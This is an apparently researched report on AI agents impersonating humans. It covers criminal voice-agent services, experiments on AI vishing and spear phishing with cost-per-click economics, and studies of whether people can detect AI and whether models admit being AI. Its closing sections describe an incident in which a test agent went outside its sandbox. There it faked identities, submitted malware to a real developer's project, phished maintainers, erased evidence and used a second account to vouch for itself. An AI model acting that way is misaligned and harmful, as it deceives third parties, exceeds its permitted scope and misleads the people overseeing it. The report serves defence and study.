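The cases support a modest estimate of what AI agents have done in real attacks. Criminals can buy AI agents that pose as human support staff, at least one group has used them on real people, and at least one person gave such an agent a passcode. The documented use amounts to 200 calls by AnonyMousKIT and an unknown share of ATHR's 243 interactions. Both services target individuals' accounts. None of the cases shows an AI agent persuading a company's help desk to perform a reset or an employee to give access to the corporate network.

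The behaviour of well-funded criminals supports the same conclusion. BlackFile hired people to make its calls, although it could surely have afforded ATHR's $4,000 price. Either its members didn't trust an agent with a call that might be worth millions, or they hadn't tried one yet.

Agent-run impersonation is therefore probably rare compared with impersonation by human callers, though the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A programming mistake exposed AnonyMousKIT's calls, and a more careful operation could have made many times as many without outsiders noticing. Victims who mistake an agent for a person will report a human caller. Call records from the companies that rent out voice agents could give a much better estimate, but a researcher has to find the criminal's account first, as SOCRadar did.

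The evidence is also old for this technology. The agent that made most of AnonyMousKIT's calls ran on a language model released in 2024 and made its last call in May 2026. The 22-second median is therefore a poor guide to how long people would stay on the line with a caller built on a current model.

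## How much do AI agents add to the success and scale of impersonation?

Measuring how much AI voice agents add to impersonation requires comparing their success rate and cost per attempt with those of human callers. Records from real attacks don't settle either comparison, because nobody had AI agents and human callers try the same victims. Researchers have come closer in experiments on volunteers, and on employees whose employer had approved a phishing exercise.

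The results suggest that AI increases the scale of impersonation more than its success rate. In one large experiment, a human expert got more than twice as many clicks per email as an AI, but spent seven minutes on each one, while the AI's emails cost about three cents each.

### ViKing's phone calls

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built ViKing, the research system for automated vishing calls, from a phone line, speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis, all commercially available. They described it in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* and published the study in 2025 as *Sounds Vishy*.

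The researchers recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked each to play a secretary at a fictitious company. The participants had a sheet of information about the company, some of it sensitive, and took three calls without knowing that ViKing made them all. In two of the calls, the caller wanted something harmless, such as an address for a delivery. In the other, the caller posed as an IT specialist who needed the secretary's password, a personnel officer who needed the secretary's social security number, or the head of a partner company who needed the chief executive's direct number.

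Of the 240 participants, 124 (52%) complied with the caller's request. The rate depended heavily on how the researchers had prepared the participants.

| Instructions to the participants | Disclosed sensitive information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 of 60 (38%) |
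| Be careful, because the company has already suffered attacks by phone | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The password request most closely resembles a corporate break-in. It worked on 35 of the 80 people who received it, including 6 of the 20 who were given the strongest warning.

Of the 116 participants who withheld the information, 48 put the caller off without accusing it of anything, for example by offering to pass the call to a colleague or asking for the request by email. ViKing then hung up. A good help-desk procedure would tell workers to do much the same, and it works even if they find the caller convincing.

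ViKing also made mistakes that a human caller would probably have avoided. It interrupted people who were spelling out a password. When one participant asked whether the caller knew the chief executive's name, it made one up, and the participant ended the call.

An attempt cost $0.385 on average, most of it for speech synthesis. Dividing that by the success rate gives $0.50 per success among people given no warning and $1.16 among those given the strongest warning.

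These success rates are probably much too high for a real company. The participants had nothing to lose, and someone paid to play a helpful secretary may reasonably assume that the job is to answer questions. One participant gave ViKing the chief executive's direct number but commented that their actual employer, an IT company, never gives that number out. Keepnet, a vendor that supplied some of the data for Verizon's 2026 report, reports a median of about 2% for simulated phone attacks on companies' own staff. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but that doesn't fully explain such a wide gap. ViKing's targets also didn't include any trained help-desk workers with a reset procedure to follow.

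The experiment also had no human callers for comparison. It shows that an AI could get a password out of someone in 2024, but not whether a person telling the same story would have done better or worse.

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026) found that leading AI voice models performed about as well as human scammers. In the study, 4,100 US adults heard recordings or read transcripts of scam calls made by AI or humans and said whether they would comply. Overall compliance was 16.5%. It was highest for calls about a relative in distress, where up to 36% said they would or might do as the caller asked.

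That is good evidence that an AI voice reading a scam no longer puts people off. It is weaker evidence about agents, because a recording never has to answer an unexpected question, and ViKing lost at least one target over such a question. People may also be wrong, in either direction, about what they would do on the phone.

### Why two email experiments disagree

The evidence is better for email, because researchers can test it on people doing their normal work. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training.

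For 3,310 of them, software searched the web for each person's email address, summarised what it found and wrote a tailored message, such as a conference invitation. A security researcher did the same by hand for 100 people, with five minutes to read about each person and two to write. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by an AI.

| Type of email | Sent | Click rate |
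|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4,331 | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human | 100 | 24.2% |

The human figure is based on 24 clicks on one author's emails. With a sample that small, the author's true rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 34%, but even the low end is well above the AI's rate.

AI personalisation probably improves on generic email by less than the near-tripling in click rate that Czybik and colleagues report. The software could personalise emails only for people it could find online, and those people were also more likely to click on generic ones. As a check, the researchers sent generic emails to 600 of these people, and about 6% clicked. Among comparable people, AI personalisation therefore raised the click rate from about 6% to 10%, which is still a useful gain for an attacker.

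People were also less likely to click when the software had found a lot of information about them (6.3%) than when it had found a small or moderate amount (about 12%). Czybik and colleagues found that with a long profile the AI tended to paraphrase and go off topic, so less of the person's information ended up in the email. People with a large online presence may also be warier.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of detail in a survey of 180 US workers. They saw AI-written phishing emails with increasing amounts of workplace detail, from the employer's name up to a coworker and a shared project. Each additional level raised by 28% the odds that a participant would say they intended to click. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing, so the results are better evidence of what makes a pretext convincing than of how many people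 would click at work. Details that were wrong, vague or out of place in an email made participants suspicious. A human writer who has read a few web pages about the target can often tell which details to leave out.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported a different result in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (February 2026). They emailed 101 volunteers, mostly students and researchers, in four groups of about 25. A generic scam email got clicks from 12% of its group. Emails written by human experts and emails written by an AI working alone each got clicks from 54%. AI emails that people checked and edited where necessary got clicks from 56%.

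The results differ mainly because the two experiments used different kinds of human-written emails. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, the experts sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join a research project broad enough to interest almost anyone at a university. The AI wrote a separate email for each person and could mention the recipient's work. In the German experiment, the human author also wrote a separate email for each person, and easily beat the AI.

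The AI systems differed too. Heiding and colleagues used one of the best commercial models of 2024, while Czybik and colleagues used small models that an attacker could run privately on a single graphics card. When Czybik's team tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than the small models had.

The tie at 54% is also very imprecise. Only 24 people received the experts' email, and 13 clicked, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. In 11 of those emails, a formatting error turned a large block of text into a link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. The difference may be chance, but without the error the AI might have had the higher click rate.

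All click rates were higher in the smaller study, probably because of how the researchers recruited participants. The volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers what they worked on, while the university's employees had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming. The rates therefore can't be compared directly between the two experiments, although the rankings within each can.

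Both results can be true, because a strong model that tailors every email can roughly match an expert who writes one email for a whole group, while a small model falls well short of an expert who tailors every email. Neither team tested a strong model against an expert who tailors every email, so neither result shows whether AI has caught up with skilled humans.

AI may well have caught up with the human author by now. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of the AI emails they generated in 2024 needed no changes, up from 25% a year earlier. Models have improved a great deal since, and the human author's 24% to 10% lead was over models that were small even at the time.

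### A week of conversation

Some impersonators take days or weeks to win a person's trust before asking for anything. The criminals who posed as senior US officials in 2025 built rapport first. This is slow work for a person, and the only experiment on it found that an AI was better at winning trust.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which someone befriends or courts a victim online and then steers them into a fake investment. They asked 22 participants to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' playbooks and, on the seventh day, asked the participant to install a harmless app.

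The AI persuaded 46% of the participants to install the app, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it 70–80% of their messages. Several praised it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive".

In a group of 22, those percentages amount to ten people and four. The recommended apps also differed, with the AI suggesting a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game, so some participants may have had more use for one than the other.

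The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not professional fraudsters. They chatted with strangers as part of their normal work and had no financial stake in the outcome. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better. Still, software can handle dozens of conversations without neglecting any of them, which even a motivated scammer can't do.

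The experiment required participants to chat every day, which removed one of the hardest parts of the fraud. Most people ignore a stranger's message or soon stop replying, and the experiment can't show whether an AI would keep them interested. Installing a harmless app is also a much smaller step than sending money or handing over a login.

### What would it cost to target 10,000 people?

If an attacker emailed 10,000 people and the click rates from the German experiment held, generic emails would get about 390 clicks, AI-personalised emails 1,000 and human-personalised emails 2,420.

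The AI emails would cost about $300 to produce, at three cents each. The human emails would take seven minutes each, or 1,167 hours in total, about seven months of full-time work for one person. The cost of that work depends on the assumed wage. Heiding and colleagues use two wages in their economic model: $34.55 an hour, the US average in January 2024, and $2.25 an hour, their estimate of the global average. They also put the cost of sending an email at one cent. The table applies these figures to all three methods and treats the time needed to write one generic email as free.

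| | Generic | AI-personalised | Human-personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected clicks | 390 | 1,000 | 2,420 |
| Total cost at $2.25 an hour | $100 | $400 | $2,725 |
| Total cost at $34.55 an hour | $100 | $400 | $40,400 |
| Cost per click | $0.26 | $0.40 | $1.13 or $16.70 |

The human author gets more clicks per email, but the AI gets more per dollar. With a budget of $400, the AI can email all 10,000 people and get 1,000 clicks. For the same money, a human author paid the US wage could write only 99 emails and would get about 24 clicks. At the lower wage, the author could write nearly 1,500 emails and get about 355 clicks.

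Generic emails cost even less per click, so an attacker with an unlimited supply of addresses might not bother to personalise. Personalisation is worth paying for when the attacker has a limited list, such as one company's employees, and wants more clicks from it. Switching from generic to AI emails yields 610 more clicks at about $0.49 each. Switching from AI to human emails yields another 1,420, but each of those costs $1.64 at the lower wage or about $28 at the higher one.

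Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful attack brings in $136 and that, in their middle estimate, 2.35% of clicks lead to one, so a click is worth about $3.20. At that value, AI personalisation brings in enough extra clicks to cover its cost at either wage, but human personalisation does so only where labour is cheap.

The 2.35% is the least reliable number in this calculation. Heiding and colleagues took it from legitimate online marketing because they found no credible figure for phishing. Neither email experiment produced one, because the links led to a training page or a survey, where nobody could enter a password. Someone who reaches a copied login page, as the Odido employee did, can still stop before entering anything. At a company with phishing-resistant MFA, a thousand clicks on copied login pages might yield no working logins.

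The calculation also leaves out the cost of building the AI system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that development takes 260 hours, or about $16,000 at an engineer's wage. For a single campaign against 10,000 people, that would raise AI's total cost to about $16,500, far more than cheap human labour but less than half the cost of labour at the US wage. Per click, however, AI and labour at the US wage would cost about the same. The attacker pays for development only once, and AI coding tools have probably made it considerably cheaper since the estimate. Criminals can also buy a finished service.

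Spam filters would do little to change the comparison. The university in the German experiment had agreed to let the emails through, but when the researchers tested its commercial filter on them, it flagged only one of 3,949.

### Cheap labour and valuable targets

AI has a smaller cost advantage on the phone, at least on 2024 figures. ViKing's attempts lasted 109 seconds on average, and the AI cost about 35 cents per attempt on top of phone charges. A human caller's time would have cost about $1.05 at the US wage but only 7 cents at the global average. Human callers also spend time on numbers that nobody answers, so their labour costs more than these figures. AI prices have since fallen. AnonyMousKIT's calls cost slightly less than ten cents each, although most were much shorter than ViKing's.

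Fraud insiders describe the same trade-off. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors who had been forced to work there. In one operation the researchers examined closely, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, mostly through scripted text messages, which seems like ideal work for AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI every day, but mainly to translate, polish or draft messages that a person then sent. None reported that AI ran the whole fraud. They said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

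That comparison will probably come to favour AI as prices fall. Police raids on the compounds would speed up the change, because an AI agent doesn't need a building full of workers that the police can find. But the bosses may keep people for the final stage, when the victim hands over the money. According to the insiders, only the most skilled staff are given this job, because one mistake can waste weeks of work.

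Criminals who break into companies have even less reason to save money on human labour, because they often need only one employee to make a mistake. At the German experiment's click rates, an attacker would need about ten AI emails to expect one click, which would cost 30 cents. A human writer would need about four emails, which would take roughly half an hour. Someone hoping to extort millions of dollars will hardly mind paying for that half hour, especially if a clumsy email could alert the security team.

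The savings from AI matter much more to a thief who makes a little money from each of thousands of victims than to one who targets a company. This fits the known cases, in which ATHR and AnonyMousKIT targeted individuals, while BlackFile used human callers to get into companies. The danger from AI to a company's help desk will therefore depend less on how cheap the calls become than on whether an agent can become as persuasive as the best human callers. No published experiment has yet tested this on a real help desk.

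## Can people find out, by listening or asking, that they are dealing with an AI?

A help-desk worker who suspects that a caller is a machine can listen for signs or ask, but neither method is reliable. In most experiments, people tell AI voices from human ones better than chance, but not accurately enough to act on their judgment. Whether an AI admits what it is depends heavily on its operator's instructions.

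### Listening to scam calls

In February 2026, Bhatti and colleagues tested whether people could tell AI voices from human ones in scam calls in *Can You Tell It's AI?*. They played 16 clips, each 10 to 15 seconds long, to 22 people in the United States. Two men recorded eight of the clips, and speech software produced the other eight from the same scripts. Participants labelled each clip AI, human or unsure, and were right 37.5% of the time.

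That is below 50%, but picking one of the three options at random would score only 33%, because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer.

A better measure is discriminability, or d′, which compares how often a listener says "AI" to AI clips with how often they say it to human ones. It is the difference between the two rates after each is converted to standard deviations on a normal curve. A listener who says "AI" to 60% of both kinds has a d′ of zero, and one who says it to 84% of AI clips and 16% of human clips has a d′ of about 2. In this study d′ was about zero. That fits a score of 37.5% if participants were unsure about a quarter of the time and right on half of the rest.

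A test with 22 people and 16 clips proves very little about people or AI voices in general. The clips contained only four voices, two human and two artificial, so the result may reflect those particular voices.

Participants cited hesitation, breathing and emotion as signs of a human, although the researchers had written the same "um"s into both versions of each script. They tended to label flat or very clear voices as AI, even when the speaker was human. The most common answer was wrong for six of the eight AI clips and five of the eight human clips. Nearly half of the participants were "very confident" about at least five of their answers. Those who had taken security training got an average of 9.6 clips wrong, compared with 10 for the whole group.

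### Larger studies of AI voices

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, report the largest listening study so far. In their online game, players heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or fake. They collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on real recordings and clips generated by 138 speech systems, and compared the results with those of a similar game from 2021. The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it.

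| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake speech identified as fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real speech identified as real | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| d′ | 1.2 | 0.9 |

People seem to have become worse at telling fake speech from real, as well as more distrustful of real speech. Müller and Choong conclude that only the distrust has grown and that people are no worse at hearing fakes. This is doubtful, because greater suspicion alone would have led listeners to catch more fakes, and they caught slightly fewer. The two games used different clips, which may account for some of the change.

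Players did worst on voices from commercial services, which criminals can rent, and identified only 61.3% of them as fake. Suppose 1 in 100 callers to a help desk is an AI with such a voice, and the worker judges as accurately as these players. In 10,000 calls, the worker would suspect 61 of the 100 AI callers and about 3,550 humans, so more than 98% of the suspected callers would be real people. In practice, a worker who expects few AI callers would suspect far fewer people but miss more of the AIs.

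People's accuracy at detecting voice clones varies widely between studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds accuracy between 60% and 80% in many of them and near 40% in some. In one of the experiments with low accuracy, students heard a clone of a professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. Knowing someone's voice may therefore be little protection, as seems to have been the case for Fideuram's chairman.

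A voice clone can be better at passing for a particular person than at passing for human. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone and its original for the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified AI voices as AI about 60% of the time. Listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also tended to call clones human, whereas Müller and Choong's players tended towards suspicion. The direction of this bias probably depends on the clips and on what the researchers told people to expect.

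Training helps only a little, if at all. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices without making their answers more accurate. Müller and Choong's players, who learned the right answer after every clip, were correct 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15. Some of that gain may come from weaker players quitting earlier. Help-desk workers rarely get such feedback, because most never find out whether a caller was a human or an AI.

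### Can people tell in a conversation?

A conversation gives people more clues than a clip. The strongest evidence that people can use these clues comes from *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which recorded volunteers talking to nine voice systems from 2025 and had 397 other people judge the recordings. The judges took the systems for human only 7% to 31% of the time, and recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems' replies made sense, but their rhythm, emotion and manner revealed that they were machines.

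The researchers had evened out the pauses and discarded conversations in which a system revealed what it was, so the systems might have fooled even fewer people on live calls. But these were general-purpose assistants told to act human, and an attacker can choose a voice built for phone calls. Voice systems have also improved since. The study is good evidence that people listening for an AI could usually hear the difference in 2025, but weaker evidence that a worker taking a routine call in late 2026 would.

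People are much worse at spotting an AI in writing, where there is no voice to give it away. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 people for a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In each round, a judge exchanged messages with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a shy young person who used internet slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they weren't just guessing.

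But *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's instructions more strictly, and only one participant mistook the model for a human. The study used GPT-4, which is two years older than GPT-4.5, so the stricter rules may not be the main reason for the difference.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports the most recent test, which used a newer model and set no time limit. In May 2026, 36 people in Finland questioned ChatGPT 5.2 and a human in Finnish. The researchers expected the model to struggle because it would have seen relatively little everyday Finnish in training. Of the judges, 17 correctly picked the human, 16 picked the model, and three were too unsure to count. Because the sample was small, the true accuracy of judges who decided could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

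Judges in Finland often relied on language cues, such as slang or a missing comma, and were wrong more often than right when they did. Questions that drew on the known weaknesses of language models seemed to work better. Jones and Bergen's judges did best when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, and tended to do worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Saying bizarre things would be impractical for a help-desk worker who has to check every employee who reports a lost phone.

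The judges in all these tests also knew they might be dealing with an AI, and finding out was their only task. A worker busy solving a caller's problem will probably notice less.

### What do people ask?

People often don't ask whether they are dealing with an AI, even though asking seems simpler than listening for signs. In Jones and Bergen's study, judges asked outright in only 19% of games whether they were talking to a human.

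*RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the most detailed study of what people ask and how AI models respond. The researchers first surveyed 503 people in the UK and found that 63% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. About nine in ten of the experiences they described involved customer service, and few involved fraud.

The researchers then gave about 750 people in 49 countries short scenarios, such as a call with a bank or a message from a supposed charity worker. Participants wrote or recorded what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to a human. They gave 3,152 replies in five languages.

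| What the reply did | Share |
|---|---|
| Asked directly about being an AI or a human | 31% |
| Asked about the other party's life, feelings or background | 18% |
| Asked for something an AI might be unable to do, such as a video call | 11% |
| Tried a trick that works on AI models | 3% |
| Made no explicit attempt to find out | 37% |

In the scam and dating scenarios, people asked directly whether they were dealing with an AI less often than in the customer-service ones. The researchers suggest that someone on a dating app avoids asking so as not to offend a real match. A worker who asks a senior colleague "Are you a robot?" also risks causing offense.

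The last row includes people who ended the conversation or asked how the caller had got their number. *RealityTest* counts these responses as not probing for an AI, which is fair for its purpose. But against an impersonator, asking how they got the number is arguably better than asking whether they are an AI, because it tests whether the caller is entitled to what they want.

### When do models admit to being AI?

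In 2024 WIRED reported that a phone bot from the company Bland AI had told testers it was human, sometimes without being told to lie. *RealityTest* shows that this behaviour was still common among models from 2024 to early 2026.

The researchers gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer-service agent, without mentioning disclosure. They then asked 17 text models the direct questions from their collection and played recordings of those questions to six speech models. They counted a reply as disclosure only if the model clearly stated that it was an AI.

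Disclosure rates ranged from 8% (Mistral Large) to 92% (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5) in text, and from 10% to 57% in speech. Rates also varied widely between models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 disclosed 86% of the time, compared with 13% for its older GPT-4o. Across the evaluation, models claimed outright to be human in 35% of their responses.

Disclosure also depended heavily on the scenario. In text, models disclosed that they were AI in 72% of cases when their role was to collect information, but in only 23% when they played a caller in a financial scam. In spoken scam cases, the rate was 13%. Nobody had told the models to hide anything, so they apparently treated the deception as part of the role.

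The wording of the question explained more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model did (26% against 18% in text, and 37% against 10% in speech). This is probably partly because direct questions vary so much. The benchmark counts both "Are you AI or human?" and a request to speak to a real person as direct questions. A model in a customer-service role can helpfully answer the request by offering a transfer, without revealing what it is. Spoken questions also differ in accent, hesitation and recording quality. Even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI only about 40% of the time when asked the least effective questions.

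The model still matters, since replacing the worst one with the best would raise disclosure by 84 percentage points. But the person on the phone can choose only the question, not the caller's model. The evidence favours asking a plain question that names AI. It also favours rephrasing the question over repeating it, because models asked the same question in five separate runs gave the same kind of answer 86% to 97% of the time. The researchers didn't test a second question within the same conversation.

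No way of wording the question helps much if the operator has told the model not to reveal that it is an AI. The researchers varied the instructions given to the three models with the highest disclosure rates in each format.

| Instructions to the model | Disclosed being an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 75–91% |
| A role | 52–78% |
| One sentence telling it not to say that it is an AI | 3–27% |

Claude Opus 4.6's disclosure rate fell from almost 90% with no instructions to below 5% with that one sentence. An earlier experiment in *Disclosure By Design* got similar results from six other text models, which all disclosed less than 1.5% of the time under such an instruction. Adding the opposite instruction, to always disclose when asked, still left the rate below 25%. In the romance-baiting study by Gressel and colleagues, models playing a human never admitted to being AI.

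### Models in professional roles

An AI may conceal that it is an AI even if the company using it never told it to. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested 16 models that anyone can download. With no role, or the role of an ordinary AI assistant, the models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of responses. When Diep assigned them human professions, the rate fell to 36.2%. It was 60% for a financial adviser and 24% for a neurosurgeon. Some models in the neurosurgeon role made up a medical school and a residency.

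These figures are not comparable with those from *RealityTest*, because Diep asked the models about their expertise, such as how they had acquired their knowledge, and never whether they were AI. A human-sounding answer was misleading, but in many cases the model was only elaborating on the biography in its instructions. The drop shows how easily a role stops a model from volunteering that it is an AI, but it is weaker evidence of whether the model would lie when asked directly.

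Diep also tested small changes to the neurosurgeon's instructions. A general instruction to put honesty first raised disclosure only from 23% to 26%, while telling the model to answer honestly if asked about its true nature raised disclosure to 67%. So a company that wants a professional-sounding agent to be open about being an AI should give it specific instructions to do so, then test them, because the effect varied widely between models.

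### Disclosure by design

*Disclosure By Design* proposes that developers build models that can still play a role but always say they are AI when someone asks directly, whatever the company using them has instructed.

The main argument for asking directly is that a question works in any channel, and a person can ask it as soon as they become suspicious. Other signals, such as a website label or a recorded announcement, depend on the company using the AI. Automatic detectors and watermarks may not give an answer during a call.

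Developers already use several methods that could produce this behaviour. They could reward honest answers about identity during training, or train the model to check its drafts against a written rule. They could also train it to resist instructions to deny being an AI, so that it learns that a company may change its name or accent but not its honesty about being an AI. A filter could also recognise the question and correct the model's reply before the user receives it. Filters are easier to update than models, but they are also easier to trick or remove. With training, the risk is that a model may learn to say "as an AI" all the time, even when nobody wants to know.

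One objection to the proposal is that many people role-play with AI companions or write fiction with a model, and they don't want a character to break the illusion. But the proposal requires disclosure only when someone asks whether the model is an AI or a human. A model may answer "Are you my girlfriend?" in character, but not "Are you a human?", so users who want to keep the illusion can avoid asking the second question.

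This reply works for most companion apps, but not for all fiction. In a detective story, one character may ask another "Are you human?" when the writer knows that an AI is playing both. A rule that covers only sincere questions would handle this better, but the model could misclassify a question, and a dishonest operator could exploit the exception by presenting a real conversation as a story.

Anthropic has adopted a rule of this kind. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 says that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if the company using it has given it another name and personality. *RealityTest*'s result for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that training had not made this behaviour reliable. Some of the failures may not have broken the rule as written, because it forbids denial, while the benchmark also counts dodging the question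 as non-disclosure. A dodge still gives little help to someone trying to find out what they are talking to. The model may also have taken some scenarios for fiction.

### When the attacker controls the model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters are public, can retrain it to deny being an AI and run it without the developer's filters. A well-funded group could build a lying voice agent this way, however well the leading developers trained their own models. *Disclosure By Design* therefore makes too strong a claim when it calls model behaviour the only safeguard that companies further down the chain cannot remove on their own.

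The proposal would do more against criminals who rent AI from a provider. AnonyMousKIT made its calls through a commercial voice-agent provider. If the model had always disclosed that it was an AI when asked, the operators would have had to find another supplier or do more technical work. But the victim would still have had to ask, and the iPhone owner in the published transcript didn't.

It would also make the answer more informative for people who do ask. Suppose a worker thinks a caller is equally likely to be human or AI, asks, and gets no admission. If AIs admitted it 92% of the time, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in text, the chance that the caller is an AI would fall from 50% to about 7%. At the 13% rate for spoken scam scenarios, it would fall only to about 47%, so the worker would learn almost nothing. An admission is strong evidence in either case, because people have little reason to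 pretend to be software.

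## Do AI agents pose as humans without being told to?

The models that hid being AI in *RealityTest* were playing a role they were assigned. But in July 2026, an AI agent invented several people without being asked to deceive anyone. It was taking a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and it used the invented people to pressure a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test.

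### The July 2026 incident

AISI, a government body, tests what new models can do, including how well they can hack. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, with seven models, of a test in which each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a small simulated network. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

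The most serious sequence began after a Mythos 5 agent failed to solve the task inside the simulated network. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent noticed a machine in the network contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The agent then searched GitHub for a project that the machine might be downloading software from, and chose one whose developers had no link to the test.

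The agent looked up the project's maintainers, opened a GitHub account and proposed a change with malware hidden in it. It then opened a second account and posed as another human user to endorse the change. It also emailed both maintainers under made-up identities. The sequence took about 34 hours, according to the timeline that software developer and blogger Willison (2026) describes from AISI's technical report.

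A member of the public became suspicious, opened the code in an isolated environment and warned on GitHub that it contained malware. The agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and claimed that the malicious part had been included by accident, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. The agent used its second account to say that it had reviewed the code and seen no malware, then used the first to thank the second for the "independent verification". A summary of the model's reasoning shows that it planned to wait a few minutes between the two posts so that they wouldn't look coordinated.

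The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agent implied that its accounts belonged to humans and that two people had looked at the code. The second lie probably mattered more, because programmers trust a change more when someone other than its author has checked it. If both accounts had carried an AI label, the maintainer would still not have known that one agent ran both.

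### How much did the test invite this?

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to test the models at their most capable. The public can't get the models in that form. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had assumed that a model with safety training would do so without being told.

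Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute takes a similar view in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She argues that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident.

This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an assistant asked to book a flight. Social engineering is an ordinary part of hacking, so an agent told to hack has some reason to try it. But a human security tester would be expected to know not to target strangers without being told. The mistake in the instructions doesn't fully explain the behaviour either, since AISI reports that in some runs the agent went outside the test even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

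Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop their models from behaving like this and still can't.

OpenAI said that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". Anthropic at first called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. In October, after its own investigation, it called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", meaning that the model itself had not behaved as intended. This admission is somewhat more credible because it went against the company's interest.

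Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs (21%). These nine runs are not evidence of nine independent decisions to deceive people, because most of the 17 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and agents in later runs found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left on GitHub.

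### Did the agent think the people were real?

In August, AISI could not say whether the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. The agent had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it really believed they were, the incident would be less alarming, because the agent would not have intended to deceive real people.

AISI staff have since tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They took the agent's notes from just before it submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 then continued the task from these notes in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, the researchers asked it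 directly about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks, even if it drew false conclusions to do so. They had no access to details of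 the training, so this explanation is a guess.

These results make it unlikely that the agent made an honest mistake, at least in the ordinary sense that it would have stopped had it known it was deceiving real people. They don't establish that it knew this in July. A model's answers to questions may not reflect what guides it in the middle of a long task, and Järviniemi and colleagues found a large gap between the two.

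### Do other models do it?

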